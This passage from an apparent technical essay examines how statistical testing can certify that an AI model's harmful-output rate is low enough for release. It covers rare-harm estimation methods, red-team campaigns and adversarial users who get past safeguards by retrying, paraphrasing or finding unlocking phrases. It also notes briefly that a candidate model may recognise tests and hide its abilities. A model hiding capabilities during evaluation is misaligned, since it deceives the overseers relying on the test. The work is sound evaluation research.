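The chance of a new kind of failure can fall while the total harm rate stays the same. In this experiment, that chance fell below 10%, but about 15% of sessions contained a failure however long testing went on. A model with one common, well-known fault could have almost no chance of an unseen failure and still be unfit for release. A limit on the total rate also covers unseen failures, since they are part of the total, so a model that passes the running gate has already met a much stricter limit on them than 10%.

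Li and colleagues' bound is most useful when known failures are common but the developer can fix them or plan for them. It then depends on the fixes working and creating no new faults. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts failures. The bounded quantity equals the total failure rate if every failure counts as a new kind, and drops to zero after the first failure if they all count as one kind. Li and colleagues add that the bound ignores severity.

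### What to freeze before the test

The laboratory should write down and date the following before anyone sees a result, ideally with someone outside the training team keeping the record:

- **The model:** one checkpoint, with its system prompt, tools, safety filters and sampling settings.
- **The harm:** the written definition for each category, and what counts as one trial.
- **The inputs:** the source, the method of drawing from it, and a sealed set that nobody has used for training or for choosing a checkpoint.
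- **The grouping:** the number and size of prompt families, and the assumed correlation within them.
- **The judge:** its version, instructions and flagging threshold, and the rules for human review.
- **The plan:** both rates, both risks, and n and c for every category, along with how the categories combine into one decision.
- **The stopping rule:** who may see interim counts, when testing may stop, the maximum number of trials, and what happens if the result is undecided.
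- **Lost trials:** how to treat crashes, timeouts and unreadable outputs. Dropping them after seeing the count could change the result.
- **Retests:** how many the laboratory allows, on which inputs, and how they share the consumer's risk. The laboratory should also commit to disclosing every attempt.

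## Harms too rare for plain sampling

If the acceptable rate is 1 in a million and the rejectable rate is 5 in a million, each one-thousandth of the rate in the running plan, the release gate needs about 1.9 million trials. It passes the model if no more than four outputs are harmful.

A model that gives a billion responses a day would produce 5,000 harmful ones daily at that rejectable rate and 1,000 at the acceptable rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Five thousand harmful responses a day is far too many if they contain instructions that could help someone build a weapon. A plan with a rejectable rate of one harmful response a day would need 9.5 billion trials, or 9.5 days of the model's entire traffic.

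Even 1.9 million trials is near the limit of what laboratories do now; OpenAI's deployment simulation replayed about 1.3 million conversations. At three minutes per output, people would need 95,000 hours to label 1.9 million outputs. If they read only the outputs that a judge flagged, and the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, they would have about 9,500 to check, which is manageable. But the laboratory would have almost no harmful examples for measuring how often the judge misses harmful outputs.

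### What a clean result can hide

Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harmful-output rate produces a clean result. The last row adds the rejectable rate of 5 in a million.

| True rate | 250 trials | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
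| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 5 in a million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A model at the rejectable rate would have a 99% chance of producing no harmful outputs on a test of that size.

Kaur also derives a harmful-output rate below which no clean result is informative, given a limit on the number of trials. Kaur compares a model at some rate with a model at half that rate, and counts a clean result as informative if it at least halves the odds that the tested model is the worse of the two. With at most 100,000 trials, no clean result can do this for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of 0.5 in 100,000, 100,000 clean trials would lower the odds by only 22%.

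This boundary depends on the number of trials and on the ratio between the two rates being compared. With 1.3 million trials, it falls to about 1.1 in a million. If the two rates differ by a factor of five, as in the running plan, it is about 9 in a million with 100,000 trials. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm lies below the boundary, because the real rates are largely unmeasured.

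A single harmful output can carry far more evidence than a clean result. Kaur calculates a ratio of about 266, measured in bits, for a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a test of 520 prompts. Several of the methods below are therefore better at failing models than at passing them.

Kaur suggests that counting borderline outputs as harmful can lift a category above the boundary. But a pass then limits only the rate of borderline outputs. Suppose a laboratory shows that these occur in less than 0.5% of trials. To conclude that grave outputs occur in fewer than 5 in a million trials, it must also show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 borderline outputs are grave. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 borderline outputs with no grave ones among them. At a rate of 0.5%, collecting them takes about 600,000 trials, as many as a plain zero-failure test for grave outputs would need.

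### The same limit in software engineering

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software, which often has to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing such a rate by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. The aircraft requirement prompted *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), as Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argued that often nobody can demonstrate that the most critical software meets its requirements, even if it does. Modelling the program's internal structure does not solve the problem, because checking the model's assumptions also takes an impractical amount of testing.

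Later sources took a similar view. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote that it was "still impossible" to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software is in operation. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

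A clean test record gives little assurance about much heavier use. Suppose a tester knows nothing about the harmful-output rate at the start and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A laboratory with 100,000 clean trials should then expect about even odds of at least one harmful output in the next 100,000 responses, which take about nine seconds to produce at a billion responses a day.

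### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling tries to learn more from each trial by drawing outputs from a model that misbehaves more often, and then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the probability that a model answers one given prompt harmfully. They draw k outputs from an unsafe "proposal" model and calculate

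estimate = (1/k) × sum over the harmful outputs of [P(output under the tested model) ÷ P(output under the proposal)]

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal gives the same answer once in five. Each harmful answer from the proposal then counts as 0.0005 of a harmful output. A thousand draws from the proposal yield about 200 of them, which add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would probably have found nothing in 1,000 draws.

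Angell and colleagues build the proposal from the tested model itself. They find a direction in its internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they blend the modified model's probabilities for each word fragment with the original's, and switch to the original partway through the answer. They tune these settings on a tenth of the prompts.

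On 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison is weak for the rarest harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary samples contain only one harmful output on average, and the researchers left out prompts that produced none. The agreement is therefore little evidence that the estimates are accurate at rates near 5 in a million.

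The same experiment showed how much a test can miss by sampling only one answer per prompt. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that produced at least one harmful output.

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest next word | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
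| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Still, most of these models clearly have a small but real chance of giving a harmful answer to many requests that they appear to refuse.

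Small changes in wording can also change those probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. The general pattern held in fresh samples of 100 answers per request, where Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

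A release gate concerns the rate across all prompts, so this sensitivity limits how much importance sampling can help. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, one prompt provides at most as much information as ten independent trials. Matching 1.9 million trials then takes at least 190,000 different prompts, however efficiently the laboratory samples the answers to each. The saving is largest when many prompts each carry a tiny risk, and it shrinks as the risk becomes concentrated in a few prompts.

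### Why the saving comes without a guarantee

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the proposal misses one of the ways the tested model causes harm. Suppose the model can give two different harmful answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 2.5 in a million. The proposal gives the first answer a quarter of the time but is no more likely than the tested model to give the second. In 1,000 draws, the laboratory sees about 250 copies of the first answer and estimates a rate of 2.5 in a million, half the true rate. Because the 250 copies all have the same weight, the estimate also looks precise. About one test in 400 includes the second answer, and its estimate is some 200 times too high. Over many tests, the estimates average out to the true rate, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased", but nearly every test understates the risk.

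No choice of proposal removes this problem entirely. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so a proposal that makes some outputs more likely has to make others less likely. If it makes the harmful outputs less likely, the laboratory needs more draws than with plain sampling. Any reduction in draws therefore depends on an assumption about where the harmful outputs are, which the binomial count does not need. Angell and colleagues give no upper confidence limit, so a laboratory cannot replace the count with their estimate and keep the stated consumer's risk.

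The estimate can serve as an additional reason to fail a model, since an extra way to fail never makes a bad model more likely to pass. This requires the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside auditor usually does not.

Newer methods can estimate the probability of much rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds the proposal by adjusting the model's weights, guided by a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. This needs no examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be impossible to collect if the behaviour is rare enough. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training the proposal.

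Those events were artificial, such as the appearance of particular words, so that the researchers could work out the true probabilities independently. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. A laboratory could allow for an error of that size, but only by assuming that the error is no larger for real harms. Yang and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from the weights seen in a test whether the proposal covers harmful paths that nobody has seen.

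Liu and colleagues do not use a proposal. Their method starts many answers with the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by the model's internal state. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting each answer's weight to keep the totals correct. In one test on a very small model that writes children's stories, the true rate of toxic endings was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version that grouped answers only by toxicity score was less than half as efficient.

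The same test independently checked Angell and colleagues' method. That method's estimates averaged 1.7 in 100,000, with a spread of 3.7 in 100,000 between runs. The best version of Liu and colleagues' method averaged 1.3 in 100,000, with a spread of 2.0 in 100,000. Neither method is reliable enough for a single run to decide a release. Liu and colleagues also lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more outputs counted as harmful, and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then underestimated the rate by 20–58%, because its proposal had concentrated on outputs that were harmful under the old definition. A laboratory that revises its definition of harm would have to build a new proposal.

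### Adding up the harmful answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a method that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt, which can't justify passing a model. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible next word fragment, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The method searches this tree, prioritizing branches that are both likely and similar to harmful answers in the model's internal activations, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches it finds.

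The true probability of harm for that prompt is at least this total, because the search counts only harmful branches it has found and may miss others. Apart from mistakes by the judge, the bound is certain, unlike a 95% confidence limit. But it can be extremely loose. For a request to Llama 3.2 3B about making nitroglycerin, at the model's standard randomness setting, the search found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. Plain counting with the same computation gave an upper limit of about 5%, more than 100,000 times as high. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was only about 3 in 100 trillion, and the upper limit was 28%.

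The upper limits are so high partly because each experiment generated only about 1,000 word fragments. But the search does not lower them. To prove that the harm probability is below 5 in a million, it would have to find harmless branches that together account for 99.9995% of the probability, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

A lower bound can therefore be grounds for failing a model but not for passing it. The bound also applies to a single prompt, so testers must multiply it by that prompt's share of use to get the prompt's minimum contribution to the overall rate. It is most useful for grave harms where the plan allows none, because it can prove that a model can give an answer that ordinary sampling would almost never reveal.

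### Forecasting the worst query

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 100 years from a much shorter record. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to the most dangerous query among the many that a model will receive. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the probability of the harmful behaviour for each query in a test set.
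2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line relating a transformed version of each probability, −ln(−ln p), to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries has a harm probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A laboratory could make this forecast without having seen a harmful output, provided it can calculate the probabilities directly.

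Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of forecasts were too low. If a gate passed every model whose forecast fell below a limit, a model at the limit might pass about a third of the time, far more often than a consumer's risk of 5% allows.

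To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they didn't count answers that gave the same instructions in different words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords. Its predictions of whether the worst query would produce harm more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Deliberate attackers violate this assumption because they adapt their prompts to the model. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test data. The experiments extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in a day would extend it by six.

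Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast using their importance-sampling estimates. They split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, used 30% to predict the chance that the worst query among the rest would exceed various thresholds, and found the predictions reliable. This was easier than forecasting real use because nearly every original request had paraphrases in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also used the observed distribution without extending its tail, so the result does not test the extrapolation that Jones and colleagues rely on.

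Both forecasts are estimates, and neither can replace the count. They also measure something different from the gate, since a model can have a very low average rate even if one query is very dangerous. They are most useful for warning a laboratory that a clean result is unlikely to last.

### Agent tasks that need several steps

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps, such as finding a weakness, gaining access and then copying data. If each step is unlikely, the whole sequence may be extremely unlikely. A laboratory can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state just before it. This avoids the problem with borderline outputs described above, where collecting enough intermediate cases took as many trials as a direct test.

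*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what testing each step of a task separately can guarantee. Its example is a published evaluation of two early Gemini models, in which the agent failed all ten runs at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, this record rules out a probability above about 6 in 100,000 of completing all four steps in one run. Reaching the same bound by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 runs, all of them failures, instead of 40 short ones.

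The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record guarantees that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps all its progress, the guarantee covers only ten attempts, because any four successes then complete the task. Limiting the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 clean test runs if failures erase everything, and about 16 million if they erase nothing. Before choosing a sample size, a laboratory therefore has to know whether its agent can save files, passwords or partial results between attempts.

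This is the only method here that can replace a direct count with far fewer trials and still give a consumer's risk. In effect it is a zero-failure sampling plan with several stages, and the 2.5% is the chance of certifying a task that is riskier than the limit. But the guarantee holds only if, at every step and whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared state. The test does not check this assumption. The agent must also have no other route to the goal.

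A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent finds a strategy that completes all four steps, and in the rest it always fails. Separate tests would show a 5% success rate at each step, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6 in a million, but the real chance of completing the task is 5%, about 8,000 times higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates from separate steps can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. A laboratory that relies on this method should therefore also run some complete attempts and treat any success as a reason to reject the calculation.

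## When users attack the model

A random sample protects a buyer even against a producer who cheats. Suppose the producer in Dodge and Romig's example hides all 30 bad pieces at the bottom of a crate of 1,000. An inspector who takes 170 pieces from the top finds none and accepts the lot. If the inspector draws the 170 at random, every set of 170 pieces is equally likely, so the lot has the same 9.1% chance of passing wherever the bad pieces lie. This holds as long as the lot's contents are set before the draw and the producer can't predict which pieces the inspector will draw.

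Election officials rely on the same fact. Stark (2023) defines a risk-limiting audit as a procedure that never changes a correct result and has at most a chosen probability of leaving a wrong one in place. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to hold against any adversary who meets certain conditions, including one who sorts the ballots into batches after looking at them. The guarantee can hold against even a very clever adversary because the ballots already exist when the auditors pick their sample.

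A release gate has no such protection, because people write most of a model's inputs after the test, and some of those people are looking for inputs that make the model fail.

### Inputs chosen after the test

Adaptive opponents do not always defeat random sampling, but *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes an attack that can. The opponent submits items one at a time and sees after each one which items the sampler has kept. If the items are numbers, the opponent can start in the middle of a range, move up whenever the sampler keeps a number and down whenever it doesn't, and halve the range each time. The sample then consists of exactly the smallest numbers submitted, so its median is far too low.

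This attack needs impractically precise numbers, and it distorts answers to questions about the order of the items. For one yes-or-no property fixed in advance, such as whether an item is harmful, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's main theorem implies that a large enough random sample stays representative whatever the opponent does. Their general formula is too loose for rare harms, since it requires about 1.8 million trials to measure a rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The theorem still shows that adaptation alone doesn't make such a sample unrepresentative. In their setting, though, all the opponent's items arrive while sampling is under way, whereas an attacker's prompts arrive after the laboratory has stopped sampling.

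*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes how other statistical guarantees fail when inputs depend on earlier outputs. One well-known algorithm estimates the sum of the squares of a long list of numbers by giving each number a random sign, adding them up and squaring the total. The estimate is correct on average for any list fixed before the signs are drawn. Someone who has learned the signs can choose 1,000 entries of 1 or −1 to match them, and the algorithm then returns a million when the true answer is 1,000.

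The binomial calculation behind a release gate assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, regardless of where the model's faults lie, but attackers choose their inputs because of those faults. Woodruff and Zhou point out that such dependence need not be malicious. An ordinary user who rewords a request after a refusal also chooses an input based on the model's last output.

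### Why an average does not limit the worst input

The harmful-output rate is an average over the input source, so it can be as low as 0.5% even if one prompt produces harm every time, as long as that prompt is rare in the source. Suppose a phrase appears in one conversation in 10 million and always unlocks a harmful answer, so that an attacker who knows it succeeds on every attempt. The phrase adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the average, and a test of 1,900 conversations has about a 0.02% chance of including it.

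The limit derived earlier, k times the rate in the test, is too high to be useful here. An attacker who sends only this phrase makes it 10 million times as common as it was in the test source, so k is 10 million for that attacker's traffic.

The average limits how common dangerous inputs can be in the tested source. If the average is 0.5%, at most 1% of inputs can produce harm half the time or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.5%. But such inputs can still be easy to find. If 1% of the source were this dangerous, someone drawing prompts from it at random would need about 100 draws on average to find one, and someone with a good idea of where to look would need fewer. The extreme-value forecasts in the previous section estimate the worst query, but only among queries from the tested source.

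### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no insight can succeed by trying often enough. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Attempts | At the acceptable rate (0.1%) | At the rejectable rate (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.3% |
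| 3,000 | 95% | 100.0% |

A model that the running plan is designed to pass therefore has about a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 1,000 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 19,500, and showing this would take about 58,400 trials with no harmful output.

The 63% assumes independent attempts. An attacker may do worse by repeating one prompt, because the model may refuse it every time, or much better by learning from each refusal.

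Whether the average rate of harmful outputs is the right thing to control depends on the type of harm. At the acceptable rate, 1,000 attempts produce one harmful output on average, whether one person makes them or 1,000 people do. The average rate is the right measure for fraudulent messages, because their damage roughly adds up. For instructions that are dangerous once anybody has them, the chance of at least one success matters more, and with enough attempts a success is nearly certain even when the average rate is low.

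Long conversations weaken guarantees in the same way. If a method guarantees only that each turn is safe with 99% probability, the simplest guarantee for 20 turns is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar turns and bounding the risk within each group and at each move between groups.

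### Attackers set the mix

Attackers also affect the average itself. If attacks make up a share a of traffic and succeed with probability s, and other traffic has a harmful-output rate r, then

total rate = (1 − a) × r + a × s

If 1% of traffic consists of attacks and half of them succeed, attacks alone produce a harmful-output rate of 0.5%. The model then reaches the rejectable rate even if it never harms an ordinary user.

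The laboratory does not control what share of conversations are attacks. Suppose attacks made up 0.1% of the conversations from which it drew its test inputs, and r is 0.1%. The total rate is then 0.15%, and the running plan passes the model 84% of the time. After release, somebody publicises an attack that works, and the share rises to 1%. The model is unchanged, but its total rate is now 0.6%, at which the same plan would pass it about 1% of the time.

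A laboratory can keep its result useful when the share of attacks changes by separately measuring the harmful-output rates on ordinary traffic (r) and on attacks (s). Readers can then calculate the overall rate for any share of attacks they consider plausible. With r at 0.1% and s at 50%, the overall rate stays below 0.5% as long as attacks make up less than 0.8% of traffic. If better safeguards cut s to 5%, attacks could reach about 8%. But s also depends partly on the attackers, so the laboratory has to say whose attacks it measured.

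### Making the campaign the trial

The laboratory can measure s by counting each attack campaign as one trial. If the true success rate is 5%, the chance that 59 independent campaigns all fail is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if all 59 fail, the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that this attack procedure succeeds against this model less than 5% of the time.

| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | Upper 95% limit on the success rate |
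|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

In the first row, one expert's campaign of 100 prompts produces no harmful output. The upper limit is 3% if each prompt counts as an independent trial, but 95% if the whole campaign counts as one trial. The expert may have started from a poor idea and spent all 100 prompts on it, in which case the later failures add little evidence beyond the first.

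Campaigns can also be correlated. If six people run all 59 and each person's campaigns always succeed or fail together, the laboratory has only six independent trials, and the limit rises to 39%.

A limit of 5% per campaign is also weaker than it sounds. If the true rate were just under 5%, 20 independent teams would have about a 64% chance of at least one success between them. The plan would also fail a good model, one where only 1% of campaigns succeed, 45% of the time. Allowing one success in 93 campaigns gives the same consumer's risk and lowers that failure rate to 24%, but for the most serious harms one success would block the release anyway.

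The red team should know the finished system's defences. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks adapted to a defence almost always succeeded if the defence involved no randomness, whereas attacks prepared without access to those defences usually failed.

### Could the red team have succeeded?

If a red team makes 59 attempts and all of them fail, the formula gives the same upper limit on the team's success rate whether the team is incompetent or brilliant. The limit is correct either way, but it describes only how often that team succeeds, so an incompetent team's result is almost no evidence about the model.

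Kaur makes this precise with two probabilities. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without a success, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]ⁿ

The first three rows of the table use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the last adds a weak red team.

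| Success against unsafe models (q1) | Success against acceptable models (q0) | Odds after one clean campaign | Odds after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | ÷ 9 | ÷ 59,000 |
| 90% | 85% | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2% | 1% | ÷ 1.01 | ÷ 1.05 |

A clean result is informative only if the procedure succeeds far more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. When the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one clean campaign of the first kind is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. Even 59 clean campaigns by the weak team cut the odds that the model is unsafe by only about 45%. A high attack success rate proves little on its own, because the teams in the first three rows all succeed against 90% of unsafe models.

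An ordinary sampling plan also needs very few campaigns when the acceptable success rate, q0, is far below the rejectable rate, q1. If q0 is 10% and q1 is 90%, a plan with three campaigns and at most one success allowed has a producer's risk and a consumer's risk of 2.8% each. If q0 is 85% and q1 is still 90%, the laboratory would need roughly 470 campaigns to bring both risks down to 5%.

Estimating q1 requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The red team attacks it under the same conditions as the candidate, ideally without knowing which is which. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

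A control with few campaigns leaves q1 uncertain. If nine of ten campaigns against the reference model succeed, the estimate of q1 is 90%, but the lower 95% limit is 61%. With q0 at 10%, cutting the odds a hundredfold takes three clean campaigns if q1 is 90% and six if it is 61%. The reference model may also be easier to attack than the candidate, particularly if the candidate recognises tests and hides its abilities.

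The other probability, q0, is harder to estimate because the laboratory needs a model it already knows is acceptable. As a fallback, Kaur assumes an upper limit for q0, which is cautious because it understates the value of a clean result.

Red-teaming and random sampling can also complement each other. *Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples* (2010), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a statistical model in which experts pick out the high-risk items in a population and inspectors sample the rest at random. If every tested item is acceptable, the model gives the probability that a large share of the untested ones are too. An AI laboratory could likewise send its red team to the areas it considers riskiest and sample ordinary use at random. But the report assumes a fixed set of items, whereas users can write new attacks after the AI model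 has been tested.

### Certificates for individual inputs

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified size to a particular input can alter a system's decision. Chen, Wei and colleagues produced such certificates for safety detectors, which read a prompt and decide whether it is harmful.

Their method replaces the detector's single verdict with an average. In one version, a program makes many copies of the prompt and hides each word fragment, or token, with probability β. The detector scores every copy, and the prompt counts as harmful if the average score reaches a threshold. Now suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. In a fraction βᵈ of the copies, all d of them happen to be hidden, and those copies look the same as copies of the original prompt. At worst, the attacker drives the score on all the other copies to zero. If the original prompt had an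 average score of g, the altered one therefore scores at least

g − (1 − βᵈ)

With β at 10% and two replaced tokens, βᵈ is 1%. A prompt that originally scored 99.5% would still score at least 0.5%. Chen, Wei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so the detector would still flag the prompt. With five replaced tokens, βᵈ would be 0.001%, which is below the threshold, so even a perfect detector could not be certified against five replacements.

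The researchers certified 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using a million randomly altered copies of each. With GPT-4o as the detector and a version of the method that swaps tokens at random instead of hiding them, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. A separate test replaced tokens in a padded region at the end of the prompt. There, the same version covered 6.41 tokens with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, but that figure does not mean the detector withstands any added text of up to six tokens.

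These numbers are small partly because replacing two or three important words can make a harmful request harmless, and a sensible detector should then stop flagging it. The researchers annotated these short requests and judged that their harmful meaning was sure to survive only about 2.1 replacements on average. When they repeated each request five times to make longer prompts, this figure rose to 14.6, but the certificates covered fewer than seven tokens.

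The very low threshold, 0.0046%, is a more serious weakness. In a check on six configurations, raising it to 10% reduced the average certificate to zero for both token methods. A detector with such a low threshold may also raise many false alarms, and the calibration on harmless prompts does not give an independent estimate of how many. Running it could also take a lot of computation. If the detector gives yes-or-no answers, it would need about 65,000 copies of a prompt at the threshold to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

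Chen, Wei and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover inserted or deleted tokens, the rest of the deployed system, or future adaptive attacks. A paraphrase usually changes far more than two tokens, so an attacker can get outside the certified range by paraphrasing. The certificates help show that a detector does not depend on a few exact words, but they are not enough by themselves to justify a release.

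### Accepting a batch from an opponent

In *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries* (1991), Lindley and Singpurwalla consider a manufacturer who offers to run tests, hoping to convince a sceptical consumer to accept a product, and calculate how much testing is worth doing. A laboratory that tests its own model to persuade a regulator is in much the same position.

*Adversarial issues in reliability* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2018) applies adversarial risk analysis to acceptance sampling. The decision maker assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants and believes, uses these to predict what the opponent will do, and chooses the action with the best expected result. This avoids game theory's usual assumption that each side knows a great deal about the other's aims and beliefs.

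*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems* (2021) applies adversarial risk analysis to an opponent who adds faulty items to a batch, makes good items faulty, or does both. The decision maker must accept or reject the whole batch knowing only its size. The example is review spam, where an unusually large batch of product reviews may indicate that someone has added fakes.

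In a model release, the batch is future traffic, and its composition is unknown. Suppose the laboratory assigns a 60% probability that attacks will make up 0.1% of traffic, a 30% probability that they will make up 1%, and a 10% probability that they will make up 5%. If half of all attacks succeed and 0.1% of other traffic produces harmful output, the expected harmful-output rate is 0.53%. The rate in the most likely case is only 0.15%, so a laboratory that planned for that case alone would badly underestimate the expected harm. A fuller analysis would also let the share of attacks depend on how often they succeed, because a model that is easier to attack attracts more attackers.

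This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but the 0.53% is not a consumer's risk in the usual sense. It depends entirely on the laboratory's opinions about its attackers, so a regulator with different opinions would get a different number.

### Promising something about a specified attacker

One reply is that a gate should limit how often an attacker with a stated level of skill, access, time and number of attempts succeeds, rather than provide a guarantee against unlimited attackers.

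Nuclear inspectors already work this way. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency measures the strength of its inspections. The agency assumes that someone has diverted a set amount of nuclear material. It then calculates the probability of finding at least one falsified item across a range of ways to divert that amount, rather than assuming that the diverter will choose a method convenient for the inspectors.

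*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a general mathematical bound on the probability that an attacker can make a randomly drawn case fail with some action from a specified set. The cases are drawn at random, as in acceptance sampling, but the attacker uses the best available action in each one.

A laboratory could combine this with the certificates above. If it drew 604 harmful requests at random from a stated source and obtained a two-token certificate for every one, it could claim with 95% confidence that an attacker who can replace only two tokens could get fewer than 0.5% of such requests past the detector. It needs 604 requests instead of 598 because each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being issued wrongly. At a million copies per request, the test would take 604 million detector calls.

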